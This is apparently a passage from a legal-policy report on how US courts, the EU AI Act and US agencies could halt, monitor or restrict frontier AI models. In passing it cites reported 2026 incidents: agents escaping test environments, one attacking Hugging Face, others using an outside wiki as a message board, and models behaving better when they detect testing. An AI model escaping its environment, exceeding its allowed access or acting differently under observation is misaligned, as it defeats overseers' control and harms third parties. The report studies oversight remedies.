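A judge who found a violation could issue a narrower order. The hacking claim, for instance, would support an order against testing a model's hacking skills in an environment with a route to the internet.

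## What an order could say, and what limits it

A judge who finds that a developer has broken the law, or probably has, must still decide what to order. Possible orders range from publishing a document to destroying a model. The more drastic orders give the company more grounds to object, and compliance with them is harder to check because the judge needs to know what the company is doing inside its data centres.

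### From publishing a plan to deleting a model

| Order | What the court would check | Who could do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or correct a safety plan | The plan is online and covers the required topics | The judge, by reading it |
| Stop a claim | The company no longer makes the claim anywhere | Customers, rivals and the plaintiff |
| Report incidents | Every incident reached the right authority on time | An auditor with access to logs, or an employee |
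| Admit an outside monitor | The monitor gets the access that the order describes | The monitor |
| Obtain third-party approval | A qualified body applied the stated standard and approved | The approving body, with the judge settling disputes |
| Withhold a release | Nobody outside the company can use the model | Customers and an auditor |
| Halt training | No training run continues in any data centre | An auditor with chip and power records |
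| Delete a model | No copy of the weights remains | A forensic examiner, who can't be certain |

An order to report incidents has to define an incident. If it covers "every loss of control", the company decides what counts. A judge could instead require the company to report whenever an agent under test connects to a computer that isn't on a written list. Logs can show such a connection even if the agent did no damage.

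Courts already appoint monitors. In 2013 a federal judge in New York appointed an outside lawyer to monitor Apple's compliance with antitrust law, after finding that the company had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview executives, but an appeals court let him continue. He mainly reviewed policies and staff training. A monitor at an AI company would also need engineers who can read an agent's logs. The company could object that anyone given access to the weights might leak them, so the order should give the monitor access to the logs but not the weights.

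Third-party approval, which Florida wants for new OpenAI models, gives an outsider more power than monitoring does. If an order requires "approval" but sets no standard for it, the outsider could refuse for any reason, and the developer would have no basis for challenging the refusal before a judge. The order should list what the outsider must test and let either side bring a disputed result back to court.

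Withholding a model's release protects customers, but an unreleased model can still attack other people's computers, as one did in July. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of the nonprofits suing the five developers, has argued that a pause needs government inspections and a power to stop prohibited work, as well as limits on public release.

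Even an order to halt training might be too narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause came after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training environment. A ban on training alone would still have allowed the company to run finished agents in the same environment.

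The main precedents for deleting a model are settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

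In both cases the FTC was taking away a product made from data the company had no right to use. That reasoning doesn't cover a model that was trained on lawful data but turned out to be dangerous. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid is closer, because the complaint was that the pharmacy chain's system flagged innocent shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid had to delete the shoppers' images and any models derived from them, and it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. All three companies agreed to their orders, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused.

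Deleting a model before trial would also destroy evidence. A judge who fears theft or misuse could order the company to lock up the weights until the case ends, much as Anthropic proposed for SB 1047.

### Terms that a judge can enforce

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document. Florida's rule is almost identical. California's courts require an order to be clear enough that the defendant knows what the order forbids, and the Instacart injunction failed because it was too vague.

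The rule protects defendants from punishment for guessing wrong about what an order requires. In International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association (1967), a judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to "comply with and to abide by" an arbitrator's award. When the dispute resumed, he fined the union $100,000 a day. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the order didn't tell the union what it had to do.

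LabMD v. FTC (2018) is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs in AI cases, especially in Florida's federal courts, where it is binding. LabMD tested medical samples, and an employee's file-sharing program had exposed the data of 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order because its only standard was reasonableness, so a judge asked to enforce it would have had to manage the programme one dispute at a time.

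An order to use "adequate guardrails" would have the same defect. So would an order that lasts until the companies prove that their technology is under human control, which is how UA.News describes the nonprofits' demand. To grant the nonprofits' request to bar autonomous AI research, a judge would also have to define "autonomously". If an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the training software and accepts its work unread, experts could disagree about whether that is autonomous research or the use of a tool.

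### Drafting a limit on capability

"No model more capable than the current one" is too vague for a court order. "Current" needs a date and a named model, and "more capable" needs a measure, because a new model might write better code but worse French. The three obvious measures are training compute, benchmark scores and risk evaluations.

**Training compute** is the easiest to check. If a company runs 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. An auditor can estimate that figure from the number of chips, their power use and the length of the run, without seeing the model.

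A limit on training compute would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after 18 months a company at its limit could build a model that would have needed 2.8 times as much compute at the start. The company could also improve a finished model without any more training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. The limit would also restrict some harmless models, such as a very large weather-forecasting model.

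**Benchmark scores** measure ability more directly. Suppose the current model gets 80 percent on a 200-question test. A new model with the same ability would score above 80 percent about half the time by luck, so the judge would have to leave a margin and might set the ceiling at 86 percent. A model whose true ability is 84 percent would then pass about four times in five. Once the best models get nearly every question right, the test can't detect further progress.

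A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but Rule 65(d) requires the order itself to describe what it forbids. A judge could put the questions in a sealed appendix, though the company's lawyers would still need to see them. A federal appeals court accepted such an appendix in a 1982 trade-secret case, Henry Hope X-Ray Products v. Marron Carrel.

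**Risk evaluations** most directly measure what a plaintiff fears. The order could forbid further training of any model that escapes from a test environment. But a model that escapes in 1 percent of runs has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 test runs without escaping. If the company then starts 10,000 runs, it should expect about 100 escapes. The model may also behave better when it detects a test, and testing its hacking skills can itself be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

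No single measure works, but a judge could use compute to decide when the company must stop and an evaluation to decide whether it may go on. An order against Ashby, an invented developer, might read:

> Until judgment, Ashby shall not use more than 3 × 10^26 operations to train any model, counting every stage of training and any earlier model it builds on. Ashby may train a model past this limit only after the monitor reports to the court that the model, when trained up to the limit, reached no outside computer in 1,000 runs of the test in Appendix A. Ashby shall give the monitor daily chip and power records from every data centre it uses.

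Ashby would know what it may not do, and a judge could decide from records whether it had obeyed. But this order blocks only one route to a more capable model, so Ashby could still build one by other means. It also includes a test for only one danger, so a plaintiff who fears biological weapons would need another test.

### Contempt, security and appeals

A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt pressures it to comply, for instance through a fine for each day of delay. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation, which the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. In United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union more than $64 million for violating a detailed order about its conduct during a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the fines were criminal, so the union had a right to a jury trial. Large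 fines against an AI company for violating a detailed order could also require a jury trial.

Vague wording also weakens enforcement. Under Taggart v. Lorenzen (2019), a federal court shouldn't hold a party in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred its conduct. If an order forbids "more capable" models without defining the term, there is such doubt about almost any new model.

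California's fixed penalties are small for companies of this size. The contempt statute generally allows a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each act of contempt. When a company intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. At that rate, a year of forbidden training would cost about $2.2 million. The threat of jail probably matters more to executives. If a court orders someone to do something they are able to do and they refuse, a judge can jail them until they do it.

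California automatically exempts the state from posting a bond as security for an injunction, while Florida lets a judge waive the bond. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759 (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. So a developer that lost a year to a state's mistaken lawsuit might recover nothing, which is a good reason for a judge to review a halt often.

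The wording of an order matters in California because an appeal generally suspends a mandatory injunction, which requires an act, but not a prohibitory one, which forbids an act. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors (2021). The board had filled a vacant seat, allegedly in violation of the state's open-meetings law, and a trial judge ordered it to rescind the appointment. The court held that the order was mandatory because it required the board to act and changed the existing state of affairs, rejecting the plaintiffs' argument that it only restored the situation before the violation. The appeal therefore suspended the order, and the board's appointee could keep the seat during the appeal.

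An order not to begin the next training run is plainly prohibitory, so it would bind a developer during an appeal. An order to stop the present run is probably prohibitory too, because California courts usually treat orders to stop a continuing activity as prohibitory, even if the defendant must take some steps to comply. The developer would argue that shutting down a run changes the existing situation, as removing the board member would have done.

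An order to "obtain approval from an outside laboratory" is mandatory, and an appeal would suspend it. An order that says "do not train without approval" is worded as a prohibition, but judges also consider what an order does. This order should stay in force during an appeal if the company could comply simply by not training. An order to give a monitor the company's records is mandatory regardless of its wording.

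Because of this difference, an appeal by Ashby would suspend its duty to send records to the monitor but leave the compute limit in force. Without those records, the monitor might be unable to clear a model for further training, so Ashby would have a reason to cooperate during the appeal. Either side can also ask the appeal court to change which parts of the order are suspended. Uber and Lyft got their injunction suspended that way.

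### Whether training is speech

A court order that forbids speech or publication before it happens is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment rarely allows. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The US government has won a prior restraint by arguing that publication could lead to catastrophe. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication, writing that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin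 newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article.

The case helps AI plaintiffs less than Warren's language suggests, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government seek injunctions against disclosing such secrets and no appeals court reviewed his decision. The case also showed that an order can easily become useless when other people have the same knowledge.

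To challenge an order against training under the First Amendment, a developer would first have to show that training is speech. It could cite Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that creating and sharing information are speech. It could also argue that a ban on training restricts what the model would have written, just as a ban on cameras would restrict films. The state would answer that training is a long calculation that communicates nothing while it runs, and that the order is meant to prevent escapes and attacks, regardless of what the model might write.

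The state has the better argument when it objects to what a system does. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't stop New York from closing a bookshop that people were using for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the shop's books. An agent that breaks into a company's computers isn't expressing an opinion either. The state's argument is weaker if it fears what a model will tell people, such as how to make a pathogen, because the content is then the reason for the order.

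Publishing a model's weights is a harder case. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but still upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did. Weights are numbers that no human can read as an argument, so they may get less protection than code. In a preliminary 2025 ruling, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death.

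### Reach beyond the state

Florida wants to restrain OpenAI's work on new models, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's consumer statute provides for an injunction "effective throughout the state" and doubts that the order could have any force beyond Florida's borders.

The phrase "throughout the state" may limit an order less than it seems to, because a court with power over a defendant can generally order it to do or stop doing something elsewhere. In Steele v. Bulova Watch (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court let a federal judge in Texas stop an American from selling falsely branded watches in Mexico. But that case rested on a federal trademark statute with a broad reach. A Florida judge has to decide what Florida's lawmakers authorised, and the phrase suggests that they were thinking of conduct in Florida.

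The U.S. Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate commerce elsewhere. National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023) concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law would change how farmers work there. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge, and Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business in other states.

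The decision helps Florida if the order concerns sales. An order against offering a model in Florida unless an independent laboratory has tested it would resemble California's pork law, since the company could avoid the condition by staying out of Florida. An order against training a model anywhere without approval would bind the company even if it left Florida. Gorsuch distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state, and OpenAI would argue that a worldwide training ban does that.

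California has a stronger connection because several developers make their decisions there, but their data centres may be in Texas. In Sullivan v. Oracle (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to overtime that Oracle's employees worked in other states, even though Oracle adopted its pay policy in California. A developer could argue that the UCL likewise does not cover training in Texas. California would reply that the developer's engineers start and supervise the training runs from San Francisco, so part of the unlawful conduct takes place in California.

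### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

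President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order instructs federal officials but doesn't by itself cancel state laws, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* predicts that the task force will argue that safety-plan rules compel speech and that one state's standards would dictate how a developer manages its model globally.

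The task force could also try to stop a state court's injunction. Federal judges generally can't halt a case in a state court, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in Leiter Minerals v. United States (1957) that this bar doesn't apply when the United States itself asks. The federal government would still need a legal ground. It might argue that a halt to training interferes with foreign policy towards China, citing American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), in which the court struck down a California insurance law that conflicted with agreements the President had made with other countries. But in Medellín v. Texas (2008), the court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas law, and a general wish to stay ahead of China looks more like that memorandum than like an agreement with another country.

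So far, political pressure has achieved more against state AI laws than litigation has. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

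Congress does have that authority. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have allowed state AI laws to be preempted for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers wrote against such a freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. The freeze would also outlast several generations of models.

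The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If the bill passed, a state couldn't enact a new law requiring what the lighter orders would, such as publishing a plan or admitting an auditor. But the bill preserves generally applicable law, which should include nuisance and consumer-protection statutes. A developer would argue that an order to hire an auditor is a new obligation even if a judge issues it under an old statute. The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes treated duties under general tort law as state "requirements" that Congress had preempted, as it did for medical devices in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008).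 The FRONTIER Act's express exception for generally applicable law makes that argument harder.

On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary that changed the bill to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text wasn't yet public. Courts might have to decide whether a state law that allows a judge to halt training is "more protective" than a federal law that requires audits. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the next Congress is less likely to pass a broad override of state laws. Trump can veto a bill that he thinks leaves the states too much power.

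Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on Keith's panel that conflicting state definitions and duties would hurt smaller businesses most. That concern is reasonable for chatbots and online services, but it applies less to rules that cover only companies able to train a frontier model. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety and fraud to the states. On that view, halting a training run is better left to Congress than to a Florida judge, though Congress hasn't yet given any federal official the job.

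### Complex policy and long supervision

A California judge may decline a UCL claim that involves complex policy, and may also refuse an injunction that would be too burdensome to supervise if a better remedy is available elsewhere. Developers will use both grounds to oppose a halt, because somebody has to decide when the halt ends.

California's courts have limited the first ground. In Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (2010), a father claimed that a health plan had unlawfully refused to cover therapy for autistic children. The trial judge declined to hear his UCL claim, but an appeals court reversed because the judge might need only to interpret the plan's contract and a statute, without deciding what treatment each child needed. A suit over a missing safety plan or a broken promise to stop training is similar, because the judge can order the developer to comply without deciding what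 the rest of the industry should do.

Judges have supervised very complicated orders. Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, oversaw the AT&T breakup settlement from the early 1980s until Congress replaced it in 1996, and spent much of that time deciding which new businesses the regional telephone companies could enter. A court can therefore supervise a technical industry if it has to, but companies may wait years for permission to do something harmless, and an AI model can become obsolete in less time than a contested motion takes.

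A judge can reduce the burden by writing an order that ends when a specific event occurs, such as the completion of a new test environment, and by setting a date to review the order. An order that lasts until AI is "safe" would leave the judge supervising the company indefinitely.

### The advantage to rivals

An injunction against one developer doesn't bind its competitors. Rule 65(d) extends an order to the defendant's officers, employees and agents, and to others who know about the order and act in concert with them. In Alemite v. Staff (1930), a court had ordered a business to stop infringing a patent. One of its salesmen left and began infringing on his own. Judge Learned Hand held that the order didn't cover him, because a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". If a judge halted training at one AI company, its researchers could likewise join a rival and continue similar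 work. An affiliate that took over the halted run would probably be acting in concert with the defendant, so a developer shouldn't be able to avoid the order by moving the work to a subsidiary.

Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster next year, so the combined risk is about 5 percent. If a judge halts one and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to about 4 percent. But if the others hire its staff, win its customers and rush to take its place, and the risk from each rises to 1.2 percent, the total is about 4.8 percent. The order then reduces the risk by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. If the halted company was the most careful of the five, the total could rise.

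A two-week delay to isolate tests properly would give rivals much less time to benefit than a halt until trial. The argument that an order would help rivals is a poor reason for a court to do nothing, because any developer could make it after any violation.

The nonprofits tried to avoid the problem by suing five developers at once. An order against those five would still leave out foreign companies and other American developers. UA.News reports that the Irreplaceable Education Fund believes a pause needn't weaken the United States against China if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing. That may be right, but a San Francisco judge can't negotiate that agreement and would have to decide whether to halt the five companies before knowing whether anyone else would stop.

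## Regulators that can act without a court

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT) without first going to court. It gained this power when it began enforcing the part of the EU's AI Act that covers these models, and its AI Office does the daily work. The strictest duties apply to providers (developers that put models on the market) whose models carry "systemic risk". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

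### From an alert to a recall

The act describes five steps, but the Commission can skip some of them. The quotations come from the official text on the Commission's website.

1. A panel of independent experts alerts the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, and Springlex's *Article 18* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules, requires a majority of them to approve an alert.
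2. The Commission demands information. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers anything "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", so the Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation.
3. The AI Office tests the model, through the provider's ordinary interface or with access to source code. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information already gathered "is insufficient", or to "investigate systemic risks at Union level".
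4. The Commission requests a measure. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate".
5. The Commission fines the provider. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have "intentionally or negligently" broken the act, ignored a request, given false information or refused access to the model.

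None of these steps requires evidence that a model has hurt anyone. The act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety and society as a whole.

Oddly, the act sets a clearer threshold for asking a provider to reduce a risk than for asking it to recall a model. Read literally, the act would let the Commission request a recall without having evaluated the model. A provider would answer that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so the Commission must first consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

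A provider that refuses a recall faces a fine, while an American company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt. The maximum fine for a provider with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, hundreds of times the penalties in the American state laws. But a company that earned more than the fine from the model in Europe might still keep selling it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but doesn't set a daily rate. The Commission could presumably impose another fine if the refusal continued.

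### A missing safety framework

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. It doesn't mention safety plans. Those come from a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories.

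Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the safety plan California requires, and a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. The signatory publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so an outsider who finds nothing on a company's website can't tell whether the company has a framework.

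The AI Office would know immediately that the document was missing, but it would have more to prove than California's Attorney General. Under SB 53, the missing document is itself the violation. The EU code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had breached Article 55. That should be easy if the company can't explain how it assesses risk, but harder if it never signed the code and has its own method. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

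Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission can still ask for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, which for the riskiest models must describe safety evaluations and adversarial testing. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without requesting a measure first.

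### False answers to the regulator

American laws on false safety claims mostly protect the public, customers and investors. The EU's AI Act instead penalises a provider that gives the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This makes a violation easier to prove, because the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone was likely to rely on the information.

Suppose the Commission asks Calder, the invented company that left 40 of its 10,000 test runs unmonitored, how many runs it monitored, and Calder replies that it monitored all of them. That answer is incorrect whatever happened in the 40 runs, so the Commission would only have to show that Calder was at least negligent, whereas California would have to show that the gap was material. The importance of the runs would affect the size of the fine, which could reach €120 million if Calder's turnover were €4 billion.

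California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The Commission could seek a fine for an answer like that as "incomplete", without finding a false statement in it. The Commission can also test the model and compare the results with what the provider wrote.

But a false claim on a company's website doesn't violate this rule, so the Commission or a national authority would need another law to act on it. The rule also may not cover false statements made in informal talks. The ban on false information appears in the same clause as the duty to answer formal requests, so a provider could argue that it covers only those answers. This could matter because the Commission prefers to start with informal talks.

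Outsiders are also less able to catch a lie in a confidential filing. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety plan because the plan was public. In Europe, the AI Office depends more on its own staff and on people inside the industry. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

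### A serious concern about a model

"Serious and substantiated concern" is the closest EU equivalent to imminent risk, but it doesn't require the harm to be imminent or even likely. It more closely resembles the "may present" wording of American hazardous-waste law. No court has interpreted the EU phrase in an AI case.

An older case suggests how much evidence the Commission would need. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers gave animals to speed their growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people, though scientists hadn't proved that this was happening. In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the ban. It held that the EU can't act on a purely hypothetical risk but doesn't have to wait until the danger is fully proved. By that reasoning, a test in which a model escaped would justify a measure more easily than a general theory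 that advanced AI is dangerous.

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model is released, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its supply to the European market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) explains. A company that kept its most capable model in the laboratory could argue that the act doesn't apply to it, even if the model attacked a European hospital during a test.

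Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. The European Commission also says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 covers risks from development. The Commission could therefore probably ask a provider to isolate its tests of a model it already sells in Europe, but it would have less basis for stopping a training run in Texas.

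### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month by sending formal requests for information, which aren't findings that a company broke the law. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models, and Arab48 reports that they also included Chinese companies.

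It isn't clear whether OpenAI received one. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it was late.

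On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments so that it can test models itself. The EU's cybersecurity agency already has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and as of early December it doesn't appear to have fined a provider under these rules or restricted a model.

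### How a provider can defend itself

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. A company might promise, for example, to cut its test environments off from the internet. It would then know exactly what it had to do, as it would under a well-drafted injunction.

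Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. For other measures, Article 94 applies a rule from EU product-safety law that normally gives the provider at least ten working days to respond. The Commission can act sooner if the matter is urgent.

The provider can then go to court. The EU Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the act, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A recall "request" should count as such a decision, because a provider can be fined for ignoring it. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

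Challenging the Commission's decision in court doesn't suspend it unless a judge separately orders a suspension. Pfizer asked for such an order in the antibiotic case and lost, so the ban stayed in force during the case, and the court upheld it in 2002. A provider in Europe may therefore have to withdraw its model before it can persuade a judge to overturn the decision, whereas an American developer can usually keep working until a plaintiff persuades a judge to stop it. The European approach protects the public better if the Commission is right but harms the company more if the Commission is wrong.

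### The letter that switched off two Anthropic models

The US government has already taken frontier models offline without a court order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

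The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one this broadly.

The reported reason was that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and reached its hacking abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the problem minor and said other public models could do the same. Anthropic also said the letter didn't explain the concern in detail. If so, Anthropic had less chance to answer the government than a provider would normally have in the EU.

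The legal basis was doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer doesn't receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, but the same is true of many models it left alone.

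No court settled the question. Commerce exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and later withdrew the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion, a legal-technology company that had sued over the order, then dropped its case. The government could therefore use the same method again, and a developer might obey before a judge ruled. By October the government also had an unpublished framework for frontier models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system.

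### New York's office and the proposed shutdown powers

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. From 2027, large developers may not build or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the office. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the act doesn't expressly let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous or order a developer to stop. The Attorney General still has to sue for the act's main penalties.

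As of early December 2026, no American agency has a clear statutory power to halt a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. The Commerce Department can block foreign access if its reading of export law is right, but that law controls who receives a technology and doesn't cover an American company training a model in the United States with American staff. The United Kingdom has no such power either, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers.

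California may create a regulator that can halt a model without a court order. A state report in November proposed letting officials do this immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. These limits would have helped Anthropic in June. The legislature hasn't adopted the proposal.

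A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It might not have let the Department stop that attack, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.
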